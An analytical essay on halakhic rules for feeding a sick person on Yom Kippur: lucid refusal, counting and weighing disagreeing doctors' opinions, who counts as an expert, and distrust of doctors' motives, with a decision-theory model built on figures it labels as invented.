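Berger and Cahan, who find a right of self-determination in Mar bar Rav Ashi's ruling, think the word *tunba* (confusion) may allow an exception. They concede that the Talmud may be defining anyone who is stricter with himself than necessary as confused. But if it is instead describing patients' actual state of mind, the description may be false of a particular patient. They suggest that people should perhaps listen to a patient who is shown to be clear-headed and still wishes to refuse food.

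Klapper wrote his essays after meeting people with long COVID, some of whom planned to fast although they knew it would do them serious and lasting harm. The study sheet accompanying Karo's text on Sefaria mentions others who ignore a doctor's or therapist's advice to eat because they think the professional doesn't understand how important Yom Kippur is. Neither group sounds confused. In response to the second group, the sheet notes that Karo tells people to follow even a non-Jewish doctor, so the advice doesn't depend on the doctor's understanding of the day.

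The codes give Berger and Cahan's suggestion little support. Karo rules for the doctor without mentioning that the patient might be confused. So does Maimonides, as summarized in OU Torah's *Feeding a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, requiring only that the doctor be sufficiently qualified.

Proof that the father is lucid would not settle the medical question either, because a clear-headed man can still misjudge his own danger. By Nachmanides' reasoning, he counts as one expert at best, and one expert against another leaves a doubt, so he eats. He could fast on his own word only if his denial outweighed a doctor's claim, and no ruling in these codes gives it that weight. A second doctor who agreed with him would help his case more than a psychiatrist who certified his judgment.

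Shneur Zalman also deals with a patient who admits that he needs food and chooses to fast anyway. He applies God's words in Genesis, "I will demand the blood of your souls", to this patient, and rules that whenever a patient is permitted to eat but doesn't want to, attendants feed him against his will. This ruling is the hardest to reconcile with a right of lucid refusal, because it doesn't depend on the patient being confused.

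Outside the fast, some authorities have given patients more freedom to refuse treatment. In an essay on the duty to accept treatment, David Fink notes that Maimonides, in his commentary on the Mishnah, obliges physicians to heal but not patients to follow their advice. Solomon ibn Adret, a thirteenth-century authority in Barcelona, did require patients to follow it, reasoning that only people of perfect merit may rely on a miracle. In the eighteenth century, Chaim Yosef David Azulai called refusal "almost prohibited", partly because it implies that the patient thinks himself holier than the pious people doctors have cured.

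Nachmanides wrote in his commentary on the Torah that righteous people in the age of prophecy consulted prophets rather than physicians when they fell ill. But in his legal treatise he calls healing a commandment and part of saving life, and his first example is a patient who is fed on Yom Kippur on the advice of experts. His reservations about medicine evidently didn't apply to this patient.

Rabbis have usually tried persuasion. Melamed writes, in Peninei Halakha's *The Psychological Aspect*, that a patient whose doctors have told him to eat should do so joyfully, because he is fulfilling a commandment. Leading rabbis who expected a patient to ignore such advice used to visit him on Yom Kippur to persuade him to eat. Melamed also retells a story from the Jerusalem Talmud in which Rabbi Haggi grew very weak from fasting. Rabbi Mana told him to drink, but Haggi then decided he could manage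 and continued the fast. Mana was giving a weak man permission, and no doctor had said that Haggi was in danger, so the story is not a precedent for lucid refusal. Many later authorities have copied Mana because permission to drink can be enough to help a person finish the fast.

### When the patient or the doctor does not know

In Sefaria's text of the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Abbahu rules that if a father says he can fast and the doctor says "I don't know", the father eats. Berger and Cahan point out that this is unusual, since people would normally follow someone who is certain over someone who isn't.

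Nachmanides attributes the ruling to the stupor. Because confusion is common among the sick, the father's assurance cannot remove a doubt that the doctor has left open. Counting opinions would not explain the ruling, since the father has given an opinion and the doctor hasn't. Shneur Zalman extends the ruling to a doctor who is unsure even whether there is any reason for concern. The danger is then a doubt about a doubt, but the patient still eats, however many doubts there are.

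The Jerusalem Talmud doesn't discuss the opposite case, in which the doctor says the father can fast and the father doesn't know whether he can. Here Nachmanides does follow the person who is certain, the doctor, because most patients have no expertise in their illness. Shneur Zalman later repeated this reason.

Nachmanides thus relies on two generalisations about the sick, that they are often confused and that most of them don't understand their condition. Shneur Zalman exempts a patient who is an expert doctor from the second. Berger and Cahan could cite this as a model for exempting their lucid refuser from the first, although their patient would then fast, whereas Shneur Zalman's eats.

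### A modern reconstruction

Elementary decision theory offers a single rule about risk that might produce both halves of Yannai's ruling, though none of these rabbis calculated a risk.

Let *p* be the probability that fasting would endanger the patient, *c* the cost of breaking the fast needlessly, and *L* the loss if people miss a real danger. Feeding him is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Letting him fast has an expected cost of *pL*. Feeding him is therefore the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as saying that

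*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *c*, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. According to Klapper, people generally think the law allows breaking the Sabbath for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, which is close to this threshold.

Suppose that 2 in 100 patients like the father are in danger, so the odds are 2 to 98. If his claim that he needs to eat triples the odds, they become 6 to 98, a probability of 5.8%. If his denial halves them, they become 1 to 98, or 1.0%. Both figures are far above 0.1%, so he should eat in either case. His denial is evidence of safety, but it would have to cut the odds to about a twentieth before fasting became the better choice. A denial is even weaker evidence when the condition itself causes it, as when anorexia makes a patient refuse food or a suicidal person assures a chatbot that he is safe.

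On this account, feeding the father doesn't require assuming that he is in a stupor or that his heart has special knowledge. The two rulings differ in whose judgment people follow, but he is fed under both because the same threshold applies.

The model can also include doctors if we treat each person's statement as separate evidence. The next table assumes that a doctor's denial divides the odds by 30, while a doctor's claim of need only doubles them. This might be true if doctors warn readily and reassure cautiously. All the figures are invented.

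| Patient | Doctors | Chance of danger | At a 0.1% threshold | Ruling in Karo or Shneur Zalman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies need | One claims it | 2.0% | Eats | Eats |
| Denies need | One doesn't know | 1.0% | Eats | Eats |
| Claims need | One denies it | 0.20% | Eats | Eats |
| Doesn't know | One claims it, one denies it | 0.14% | Eats | Eats |
| Denies need | One claims it, one denies it | 0.07% | Fasts | Fasts |
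| Doesn't know | One denies it | 0.07% | Fasts | Fasts |

The numbers were chosen to produce this match, so it is less impressive than it looks. If a doctor's warning counted as much as a doctor's reassurance, the two would cancel out, the fifth row would come to 1.0%, and the patient would eat, contrary to Karo's ruling.

Nachmanides' ruling on internal wounds fits the formula less well. When no doctor is present, a patient's denial of danger is enough reason to keep the Sabbath, though by the same arithmetic it only halves the odds of danger. When a doctor is present and says "I don't know", the denial is not enough. The formula can explain this difference if a doctor's hesitation is itself a sign of danger, which is possible. A simpler explanation is that the rabbis considered whether a competent person had raised a doubt, as well as how likely the danger was.

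The formula also needs a value for the Sabbath or the fast relative to a life, and the law doesn't set one. Maimonides writes, in Sefaria's translation, that the Sabbath laws are suspended for a mere question of danger, but he doesn't say how many Sabbaths a life is worth. For those who hold that danger lifts the Sabbath altogether, nothing is lost by breaking it in reasonable doubt, so it is unclear what *c* would measure. Making *L* infinite doesn't help, because the threshold then falls to zero and nobody could ever fast, since even a healthy person runs some tiny risk.

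The law can treat a large risk more strictly than a small one, depending on how the odds arise. Klapper attributes this distinction to Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century. When a life is in doubt, Feinstein disregards majorities projected from general experience, so even a remote danger counts, but he follows a majority within a known group. Suppose that two healthy people and one who is deathly ill are in an enclosure, nobody can tell them apart, and one comes out. On Klapper's account, nobody may break a Torah prohibition to treat that person, despite a one in three chance that he is the sick one. Klapper adds that a rabbi who used this rule to forbid treating an actual patient would usually be showing his incompetence, and that a good rabbi would look for grounds to reclassify the case. Even so, the rule as stated forbids treatment at more than three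 hundred times the risk that the formula requires.

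## How disagreeing doctors are counted and weighed

When several doctors examine a patient and disagree, the family has to combine their opinions before acting. Karo covers this in three paragraphs of the Shulchan Aruch (618:2–4), to which Isserles added two notes. Under their rules, the number of doctors who say the patient must eat matters much more than the number who say he needn't.

### The rules as a procedure

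In the text on Sefaria, Karo lists cases rather than steps. His cases, with a few that Shneur Zalman adds in *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, fit into this procedure:

1. Remind the patient that it is Yom Kippur and ask whether he needs to eat. If he says he does, he eats, whatever the doctors think.
2. If he says he doesn't, or has no opinion, ask the doctors. Ignore any doctor who admits to not knowing the illness.
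3. If two or more doctors say he must eat, he eats, however many disagree.
4. If only one doctor says so, count the people who deny it, including the patient. With one denial or none, he eats. With two or more he fasts, unless the doctor who wants him to eat is an outstanding expert.
5. If no doctor says he must eat, he fasts. But if the only doctor there knows the illness and is unsure, he eats.

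The table checks the procedure against the rulings. Where it doesn't mention the patient, he has said nothing or doesn't know.

| Says he must eat | Says he needn't | Result | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | One doctor | Eats | Karo, 618:2 |
| Two doctors | Two doctors, possibly better ones | Eats | Isserles, 618:2 |
| One doctor | One doctor and the patient | Fasts | Karo, 618:3 |
| One doctor | Two doctors | Fasts | Karo, 618:3 |
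| Two doctors | A hundred doctors and the patient | Eats | Karo, 618:4 |
| The patient and one doctor | A hundred doctors | Eats | Isserles, 618:4 |
| One outstanding expert | Two doctors | Eats | Shneur Zalman |
| One doctor | The patient, and a doctor who doesn't know the illness | Eats | Shneur Zalman |

The last row goes back to Yerucham ben Meshullam, a fourteenth-century rabbi. Karo quotes him in Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Orach Chayim 618:8*, the longer commentary he wrote before the Shulchan Aruch. Yerucham says that a doctor who doesn't recognise an illness is not a doctor for that illness, but one who says he knows it still counts, even if others consider him less skilled.

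Rabbis still give patients these rules. Halpern's *Eat or to fast?*, a guide from the volunteer ambulance service Hatzalah, lists nearly the same ones. Halpern wants patients to settle the question before the fast, first with a doctor who knows them and then with a rabbi. The rules for counting doctors' opinions are for patients who didn't do that, or whose condition changed on the day of the fast.

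### Where the numbers come from

The numbers come from a step in the argument on Yoma 83a. Yannai lets one doctor's warning override a patient's denial that he needs to eat, so the Talmud has to explain why the Mishnah speaks of "experts" in the plural. In Sefaria's text, the answer is that another doctor agrees with the patient, so one warning is no longer enough. The Talmud then objects that two warnings against two denials plainly leave a doubt about a life, so the Mishnah would not have needed to say that such a patient eats.

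They therefore add another doctor to the patient's side. Now two doctors say he must eat, while two doctors and the patient say he needn't. A majority of three to two would normally decide the matter, so the editors have to explain why it doesn't here. They cite Rav Safra, a fourth-century rabbi, who said that two witnesses are as good as a hundred. But that rule is about testimony, and a doctor's opinion is an estimate, for which the majority usually decides. The editors reply that this is so only for estimates of money. When a life is in doubt, the patient eats even if the majority says he needn't.

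The largest group the editors consider on the patient's side is three. Later rabbis raised the number to a hundred by applying Rav Safra's saying. The editors also assume, without arguing for it, that one doctor is overruled by two. This assumption appears at the start, when they say that a second expert is needed once another doctor agrees with the patient.

### Nachmanides on courts and doctors

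Nachmanides sets out the same results in the treatise available on Sefaria, then reports that some authorities, including the She'iltot, decided these cases by majority. He disagrees, but first he works out how they could have read the Talmud, since its editors explicitly reject majorities.

On his reconstruction, these authorities thought that Mar bar Rav Ashi had made the case of two against three unnecessary. The editors had invented that case only because two against two seemed too obvious to teach, but two against two is no longer obvious once Mar bar Rav Ashi's view is accepted. If a patient who says he needs food prevails over a hundred doctors, someone might think that his denial of need is just as powerful, because his heart knows its own bitterness in both cases. The Mishnah would then be teaching that a patient who declines food counts as only one ordinary expert. On that reading,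 the editors' statement about majorities can be dropped along with the case of two against three.

Under the reconstruction, if two doctors say the father must eat, and he and another doctor say he needn't, the sides are equal and he eats. If only one doctor says he must eat, he fasts. Nachmanides' own view gives the same result in both cases. It differs from the majority view only when two or more doctors say the patient must eat and a larger number disagree.

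He also gives the best argument for the majority view. When a court tries a killing, the judges must estimate whether the blow was enough to kill, which depends partly on whether it landed over the heart or on the leg. They decide this by vote, even though a life depends on it. The Maggid Mishneh (on Sefaria) uses the same argument to explain why Maimonides followed the majority.

Nachmanides admits that the comparison supports the other side, but he won't set aside an explicit statement in the Talmud because of an analogy. He also thinks the analogy is poor, because everyone on a court is a judge in the case and the court needs all their opinions to reach a verdict. He says that strictly they should all have to agree, and that the Torah made a concession by letting the majority decide. A family has no duty to consult every doctor in town. Once two doctors have said that the patient must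 eat, the family needs no further estimate, and Nachmanides disregards any other doctors.

His remaining argument is that courts don't always follow the majority either. Judges can convict in a capital case only by a margin of two, so he regards court procedure as having its own rules. The margin also supports him in a way he doesn't mention, because it makes a fatal mistake harder to commit than the opposite one. A court needs more agreement to execute a man than to acquit him, just as a family under Nachmanides' rule needs more agreement to let a man fast than to feed him.

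His account explains why a hundred denials don't cancel two warnings. The daughter wants to know whether there is a real possibility of danger, not what most doctors think, and two competent people have told her that there is. The account doesn't explain why one competent person's warning isn't enough. Nachmanides says only that two doctors overrule one when all three know their craft.

### Expertise against number

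Counting gives each doctor's opinion equal weight, even though some doctors are better than others. Medieval rabbis disagreed about how much differences in skill should matter, and each found support in the Mishnah's word "experts" or in the way people choose between rabbis.

The Ran (Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Catalan rabbi) trusted expertise the most. In the passage that Karo quotes, he follows one expert against two lesser doctors, whether the expert says the patient should eat or should not, provided the expert's knowledge clearly outweighs the others' number. If this is unclear, the patient eats. The Ran's precedent is the ancient dispute between the schools of Shammai and Hillel. Hillel's school was larger, but Shammai's was sharper, and the Talmud says that a majority decides only between equals.

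Nachmanides used the same precedent to give an outstanding expert extra weight only when the expert says that the patient must eat. In that case he heeds the expert even against many doctors. If the expert says the patient needn't eat and two lesser doctors say he must, the expert counts as a single voice and the patient eats. Nachmanides reads the precedent as a reason to take the sharper minority seriously when it is stricter. He says that strictness at a sickbed means being lenient about the fast and giving the patient everything he needs.

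When the doctors are evenly split, however, Nachmanides lets the better doctor decide in either direction. He compares this to asking two rabbis a question and getting opposite answers. The questioner follows the wiser rabbi, because nobody should have asked the lesser one while the greater one was there. Joel Sirkes, a Polish rabbi of the early seventeenth century, concludes in Sefaria's *Bach, Orach Chayim 618:8* that if one doctor wants the patient to eat and a better doctor says he can fast, the patient should fast.

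Maimonides wrote only that if some doctors say the patient must eat and others say he needn't, people follow the majority or the experts. OU Torah's paraphrase keeps the "or", which leaves their order of priority open. The Maggid Mishneh takes it to mean the majority first, with expertise as the tie-breaker. According to a translator's note to Nachmanides' treatise, Maimonides always prefers the better expert. Both readings fit Maimonides' sentence, but the Maggid Mishneh's has become the usual one. On that reading, Maimonides gives expertise less weight than Nachmanides does, because he wouldn't follow one outstanding expert who said the patient must eat over two ordinary doctors who said he needn't.

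| Case | Nachmanides | The Ran | Maimonides, as the Maggid Mishneh reads him | Later rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One says eat, one better doctor says he needn't | Fasts | Fasts, if clearly better | Fasts | Disputed |
| An outstanding expert says eat, two say he needn't | Eats | Eats | Fasts | Eats |
| Two say eat, an outstanding expert says he needn't | Eats | Fasts, if the expert clearly outweighs them | Eats | Eats |
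| Two say eat, three equally good doctors say he needn't | Eats | Eats | Fasts | Eats |
| Two say eat, a larger group of better doctors says he needn't | Not stated | Fasts, if they are clearly better | Fasts | Disputed |

The first row is disputed because Isserles departed from Nachmanides. Isserles rules that a patient should be fed when two doctors disagree with two others, even if the better doctors are against it. Yerucham had said to follow the better pair, whether they are for or against feeding. Isserles adds "so it seems to me", which marks the ruling as his own judgment.

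The last row matters most today, because a patient can easily find two doctors who disagree with a whole hospital department. Shneur Zalman rules that the patient eats even if the hundred doctors who oppose it are greater experts, because two people who know medicine count as outstanding experts, just as two witnesses count as a hundred. According to the *Mateh Ephraim*, a nineteenth-century guide to the High Holy Days, the patient fasts. Melamed explains this ruling in *Who Determines Danger?* on the grounds that the doctors who oppose eating have both the majority and the greater expertise. Melamed follows the ruling and on that basis lets conventional doctors outweigh alternative practitioners.

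Shneur Zalman's position follows more naturally from Nachmanides, because if the other doctors count as absent once two have called for food, their skill shouldn't matter. But Sirkes states the rule of two against a hundred only for doctors of equal skill, so the *Mateh Ephraim* doesn't contradict his version. The *Mateh Ephraim* is also closer to how most people would choose between doctors. Two family doctors worried about a heart murmur know less about the risk than the cardiologists who have examined it. Under the *Mateh Ephraim*'s rule, though, somebody has to decide which group is "clearly" better, and a family that gets this wrong may withhold food from a man who needs it.

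Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a leading Jerusalem authority who died in 2012, suggested a way to limit the expert's role. According to his son-in-law, Yitzchok Zilberstein, Elyashiv thought that a great expert is better than other doctors at diagnosing an illness, but not at judging whether a patient with a known illness can safely fast. Zilberstein gives two examples. In the first, the expert says a patient recovering from hepatitis can fast, but another doctor says he must eat. Nobody disputes the diagnosis, so the patient eats. In the second, one doctor fears that a patient's chest pain comes from heart disease, but the expert says it is acid reflux. Here the doctors disagree about the diagnosis, so the patient follows the expert and fasts.

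The chest pain example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. One doctor has raised the possibility of heart disease, which can kill, and a single colleague's opinion is enough to dismiss it, even though experts sometimes misdiagnose chest pain. The distinction also assumes that judging risk takes no special knowledge, but a liver specialist has seen many more patients go without food during recovery than a general doctor has.

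All these rules depend on one of the two choices being safe for the patient. He can usually eat without harm, so he is fed when there is doubt. When doctors disagree about whether to operate, either choice may kill him, so a preference for caution can't settle the matter. Here Zilberstein follows an outstanding expert if there is one. Otherwise he asks a third doctor and goes with the majority. If no third doctor is available, he follows the more senior of the two, and if they are equals, he favours leaving things as they are. Apart from the outstanding expert, this is Maimonides' order, with numbers first and expertise second. So the majority rule that Karo rejected for the fast still applies in ordinary medicine.

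### Why one doctor loses to two

The principle of doubt is hardest to reconcile with the ruling that a patient fasts when one doctor says he must eat and two say he needn't. Rescuers dig through rubble on the Sabbath even at odds of nine to one against. One doctor's warning is enough to end the fast when either the patient or one other doctor says he needn't eat, so it is strange that a second opposing doctor should be enough to rule out the danger.

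The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *The Reliability of Two Doctors*, answers that one expert may be mistaken, whereas two are unlikely to make the same mistake. He compares this to an ancient view that two occurrences are enough to establish a pattern. This is a good reason to give two warnings more weight than one, but it doesn't show that one warning has no weight. A doctor who disagrees with two colleagues is probably wrong, but the law sets the Sabbath aside for many dangers that are unlikely.

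According to one report, Elyashiv thought the ruling depended on how ancient doctors worked. They judged a patient's strength by looking at him, so their opinions counted as eyewitness observation, and two eyewitnesses override one. A modern doctor who predicts the effect of a fast from blood tests and averages is making an estimate. On this account, two estimates that the patient is safe shouldn't override one that he is in danger, so he should eat. Moses Sofer, an early nineteenth-century Hungarian authority, held that all medical opinions are estimates, including those in the Talmud. If he was right, the ruling also covers modern doctors, and its conflict with the principle of doubt remains.

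Requiring a second warning once two people have denied the danger may also be a simple formal limit. Without some limit, a single nervous doctor could exempt everyone from the fast. Klapper similarly thinks the law's formal rules on majorities keep people from overriding all of Jewish law in the name of saving life.

Klapper also notices that the ruling is easy to escape. If one doctor has called for food and two people disagree, the family can keep asking doctors until another agrees with the first. The patient then eats, because two doctors who warn of danger outweigh any number who deny it. Klapper offers this as the practical solution. It protects patients, but it also makes the outcome depend on how long the family keeps looking.

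The more doctors a family asks, the more likely it is that at least two will say the patient must eat, even if he could fast safely. Suppose that each doctor independently has a 5% chance of saying this about such a patient. The chance that at least two say so is 0.7% if the family asks three doctors, about 9% if it asks ten, and 96% if it asks a hundred.

The rabbis of the Talmud were unlikely to face this problem, since few households could find even four doctors on Yom Kippur. A patient who can message specialists all week could easily face it. However, the resulting mistake is that someone eats unnecessarily, which the law tolerates far more readily than a preventable death. Halpern's advice to ask one doctor who knows the patient well would also limit the search.

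Abraham would make the counting less binding. He argues that even among rabbis the majority rules only after a formal vote in which everyone takes part, and doctors who give separate opinions haven't held one. In his view the decision belongs to the patient, or to whoever decides for him. That person may act on the minority's warning if he fears it is right, but he doesn't have to. A patient could therefore act on one doctor's warning even if two others had reassured him. He could also fast when two doctors say he must eat and a larger number disagree, which Karo doesn't allow.

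### A hundred doctors with the same facts

When a hundred doctors agree, they usually haven't each examined the patient separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be. They have read the same chart, learned from the same textbooks and perhaps relied on the same test, in which case an error in that test would mislead them all.

Suppose a blood test misses the danger in 5% of the patients who are in danger, and each doctor who reads it independently has a 10% chance of overlooking the danger when the test does show it. One doctor will then miss the danger in 14.5% of these patients, and two doctors will both miss it in about 6%. A hundred doctors will all miss it in 5%, because they are all relying on a test that doesn't show the danger in those patients. The second doctor removes most of the risk of a personal slip, and the other ninety-eight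 lower the total by less than one percentage point.

On these invented figures, Rav Safra's saying that two are as good as a hundred is nearly true of doctors, which gives some support to Abraham's explanation. A second opinion guards against one doctor's blunder, so it makes sense for the law to depend on whether a second doctor supports a warning. Further opinions mostly repeat what the earlier doctors knew, so it makes sense not to count them. The threshold formula for deciding when to feed a patient would fit the rule of two against a hundred only if doctors' opinions overlap in some such way, since a hundred independent denials would outweigh almost any two warnings.

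None of the rabbis gives this reason. Shneur Zalman calls the rule for witnesses a decree of Scripture, so he doesn't expect it to follow from how reliable witnesses are. Nachmanides ignores the other doctors because the family doesn't need them, and his argument would be the same if each had examined the patient alone.

Agreement between the two doctors who call for food is also weaker evidence if they share information. One may have trained the other, or copied the warning from the other's notes, in which case the family has heard one opinion twice. Karo doesn't address this in his rulings and counts them as two doctors.

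Elyashiv came closer to asking what each opinion adds. According to Zilberstein, when an expert disagreed with two other doctors about treatment, Elyashiv followed the expert if he had noticed something about the illness that they had missed. If all three had seen the same things and the expert was relying only on longer experience, Elyashiv followed the majority. By that test, a doctor who orders a new scan contributes more than ninety-nine colleagues who reread the old one. The same test would help with the fast, where a lone doctor who warns the father because of a new finding deserves more attention than one who is more worried than his colleagues about the same chart.

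### The patient who believes one doctor

In his note to 618:4, Isserles considers whether two opinions are really one. When a patient and one doctor say that the patient must eat, and a hundred doctors say he needn't, Isserles rules that he eats.

A patient who says he needs food prevails over a hundred doctors even when no doctor agrees with him, so the ruling looks unnecessary. But a doctor's agreement creates a difficulty, because the patient may feel nothing unusual and say he needs food only because he trusts that doctor. He would then not be speaking from knowledge of his own heart's bitterness, and only one doctor would be counted against a hundred. By Karo's count, the patient would have to fast.

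Isserles answers that people don't worry about this. He cites Karo's *Beit Yosef*, which attributes the point to an earlier rabbi, but offers no reason. One reason may be that nobody could apply the opposite rule. Most patients learn what is wrong with them from a doctor, and what they are told affects what they notice. A man who hears that his blood sugar is dangerously low will pay attention to his trembling hands. Neither he nor his daughter could say how much of his claim is based on what he feels and how much on what the doctor told him. The principle of doubt also supports Isserles, because the patient may well be reporting something he feels.

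Melamed cites the ruling to permit a patient to eat when an alternative practitioner has convinced him, against conventional medical advice, that he must. This goes further than Isserles, who says only that people shouldn't suspect the patient of repeating what he has heard. In Melamed's case, everyone knows that the patient's conviction came from someone else. His ruling makes more sense if a sincere belief is enough, whatever its source, than if patients are believed because they can feel what doctors can't.

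The same question arises when a patient says he doesn't need to eat, and in that case counting his opinion works against him. Suppose a father's family doctor tells him that he can fast. The father trusts this doctor and says he doesn't need to eat, but a second doctor examines him and says he must. Karo counts two opinions for fasting and one against, so the father fasts. But if the father was only repeating what the family doctor told him, there was one medical opinion on each side, and he should have eaten.

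Neither Karo nor Isserles raises this possibility. Shneur Zalman treats the doctor's agreement as a reason to trust the patient more, since it suggests that he isn't confused. That inference is sound only if the father formed his opinion independently rather than taking it from the doctor. Ignoring the source of a patient's opinion is cautious when he asks for food, but it can lead to his death when he declines it. The daughter could ask her father whether he feels able to fast or is relying on what his doctor said. If he is relying on the doctor, the principle of doubt gives her a good reason not to count his opinion as a second denial.

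## Who counts as an expert and how far doctors are trusted

Applying the rules for counting opinions requires knowing whose opinions count. Karo writes of an "expert doctor", but the daughter may have only a neighbour who has seen the same illness before, or a doctor who tells all his patients to eat. A warning of danger can count even when the person giving it has little authority. Rabbis have required more authority from people who say that a patient is safe, and some have doubted whether any doctor can say so with certainty.

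### Non-Jewish doctors

In the text on Sefaria, Karo tells people to feed a patient on the word of an expert doctor, "even if he is a non-Jew" (618:1). The Mishnah is much warier of non-Jewish healers, allowing idolaters to heal a Jew's property but not his person. In *רופא גוי* ("A Non-Jewish Doctor"), Fixler describes three explanations the Talmud gives for this distinction. The first separates paid treatment from free treatment, and the second separates minor illness from dangerous illness. The Talmud settles on the third, in which "property" means the man's animals.

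Karo keeps a version of this ban elsewhere in his code. According to Sefaria's French translation, *Des cas où il est permis de se faire soigner*, a Jew whose illness is grave enough to override the Sabbath may not accept treatment from a pagan doctor who isn't known for great skill, because the doctor might harm him on purpose.

The two rulings are compatible, because a malicious healer can kill his patient, whereas a malicious doctor who tells the father to eat can only make him break the fast needlessly. Falsely telling him that he can fast would be far more dangerous, but Karo's sentence about the non-Jewish doctor doesn't mention that case. Shneur Zalman covers it in *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, where he gives a doctor who is a woman or a non-Jew the same standing as the most qualified Jewish man, whether the opinion is lenient or strict. Such a doctor can therefore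 contradict a Jewish colleague who says the patient must eat. A modern summary of Shneur Zalman's rulings, *Illnesses which require a Doctors evaluation*, refers readers to other opinions on this point.

Neither code says how a doctor proves his skill. Shmuel Yehuda Kauder, writing about two hundred years ago, counted every doctor of his time as an expert because government-appointed physicians had examined them all. By that standard, a medical licence is enough today, although a licensed doctor who doesn't recognise the patient's illness still counts as a layman.

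### Nachmanides and the midwife

An early rabbinic text seems to deny women this standing. In one version, people don't break the Sabbath on the word of women or Samaritans (a neighbouring community that kept the Torah but not the rabbis' teachings), but people do add a Jewish opinion to theirs. Some commentators concluded that a woman's warning isn't enough until a Jewish expert agrees. Her opinion then adds to the count, just as some witnesses who are invalid alone can support others.

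Nachmanides, in the treatise on Sefaria, rejects this view about women and says that people certainly break the Sabbath on an expert woman's word. He cites the rules for childbirth as evidence. The Mishnah has people summon a midwife from one place to another on the Sabbath, and calls her a "wise woman". Another early teaching says that a companion lights a lamp or brings oil for a woman in labour if she needs it.

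Nachmanides also argues from the wording of the version he accepts, which concerns who should carry out the work and so has no bearing on whose medical opinion to follow. On this reading, people shouldn't assign the work specially to women or Samaritans, who might conclude that Jewish men are unwilling to break the Sabbath themselves but don't mind if others do. Nachmanides thinks women are liable to make this mistake because they are easily swayed, so he defends their medical knowledge without thinking highly of their judgment in general.

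The midwife example doesn't quite prove his case. The law already presumes that childbirth is dangerous, so she and the companion only decide what the mother needs. Still, it would be odd to trust a woman to decide which lamps to light on the Sabbath and then reject her warning that a patient may die. Shneur Zalman applies the same trust to food on Yom Kippur. He writes that most women know what a new mother needs, so people may rely on them if they say small portions won't be enough for her.

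Israel Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German commentator, inferred from the Mishnah's phrase "wise woman" that people may send for a more skilled midwife even if another is already there. Maimonides speaks of following a professional physician "of that locale". A note on Sefaria cites the modern scholar Yosef Kapach, who took this to mean that a household may rely on the local doctor without consulting a greater one further away.

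### Laymen who recognise the illness

In section 328:10, Karo cites an opinion that people may break the Sabbath without a professional's advice. Shneur Zalman gives the conditions in *Section 328 The Laws Governing Care for the Sick on Shabbos*. If no expert doctor is present and somebody says that he recognises the illness and thinks it requires breaking the Sabbath, his word is enough. Shneur Zalman reasons that everyone is "somewhat expert" in these matters and that a possible danger to life is enough to permit the breach. The layman may even be unsure whether the breach is necessary, as long as he knows the illness.

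Suppose a daughter nursed her mother through the illness her father now has. If he collapses on the Sabbath and no doctor is there, she can establish the danger herself. But if an expert arrives and sees no need to break the Sabbath, people follow the expert, even if she is certain he is wrong. If a second doctor had given the same warning as the daughter, the danger would have been in doubt, and the household would have broken the Sabbath. Berger reads Karo's line as an opinion that people need not listen to a physician, since laymen are also experts to some degree. Under Shneur Zalman's version, laymen may not disregard a physician in this way.

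Most patients are laymen, yet a patient's claim of need overrides a doctor's denial, while his daughter's warning does not. If the patient's claim counted only because everybody knows a little medicine, the doctor's denial would override it too. His claim must therefore count for another reason, such as what he can feel.

The Mishnah Berurah restricts the rule about laymen to Jews. According to AllDaf's *A Dangerously-Ill Person*, its reason is that a Jew understands what it means to violate the Sabbath. Shneur Zalman's reason is that people don't presume an ordinary non-Jew to be an expert. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that everyone is somewhat expert, since being Jewish doesn't help anyone recognise an illness. The Mishnah Berurah's reason is better, because a person who takes the Sabbath seriously is less likely to call for violating it over something trivial. His warning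 is therefore stronger evidence of danger, much as a patient's request for food is stronger evidence if he knows that it is Yom Kippur. A doctor's professional knowledge makes up for this difference, and the Mishnah Berurah accepts the judgment of a non-Jewish doctor who calls for treatment.

The restriction may not matter much in practice. *Illnesses which require a Doctors evaluation* tentatively allows anyone who suspects a danger to life to break the Sabbath when no doctor is available. If a non-Jewish neighbour's warning makes the daughter fear for her father, she can act on her own suspicion.

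For the fast, Shneur Zalman says that if no expert doctors are available and a patient grows so weak that most of the people around him think he is in danger, they feed him, even if none of them recognises the illness. One person's opinion would be enough only if that person knew the illness. The rule helps when a patient is visibly failing, but not when the danger doesn't show, such as a disturbed heart rhythm in a man who looks well.

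### Doubts about the doctor's motives

Netanel Auerbach, in *הרב ישראל ליפשיץ* ("Rabbi Israel Lipschitz"), a Hebrew survey of the literature on trusting doctors, distinguishes the reliability of medicine from the honesty of the individual doctor. Lipschitz was not hostile to science, and his commentary discusses smallpox vaccination and dinosaurs. But he ruled that a non-Jewish doctor has no authority to let a Jew eat on Yom Kippur. He believed such doctors wanted to draw Jews away from their religion, and said he had seen it happen. His son extended the suspicion to Jewish doctors, writing that most of them no longer believed in the Torah and deliberately advised patients to eat forbidden food and break fasts.

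Later authorities mostly rejected this. The Mishnah Berurah relies on a non-Jewish doctor even when he says to break a Torah prohibition. Hezekiah Medini, a contemporary of its author, answered the son's charge by arguing that even if a Jewish doctor ignores the commandments himself, nobody should suspect him of trying to make a fellow Jew sin. Moshe Feinstein used the same reasoning to advise patients to choose an expert who isn't observant over an observant doctor who isn't an expert.

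Even if Lipschitz was right about the doctors he had met, his conclusion was risky. A doctor who wants Jews to eat will sometimes give a true warning, and a patient who ignores all his warnings may die. If such a doctor tells a patient that he can fast, the patient has more reason than usual to believe him, because the advice goes against the doctor's bias.

### Melamed's conscientious doctor

Eliezer Melamed makes a milder version of the complaint in *Who Determines Danger?*, where he says that many doctors tell every sick person to eat and drink on Yom Kippur. He says some are overcautious, some don't respect the fast, and others wrongly believe that tiny portions are not forbidden at all.

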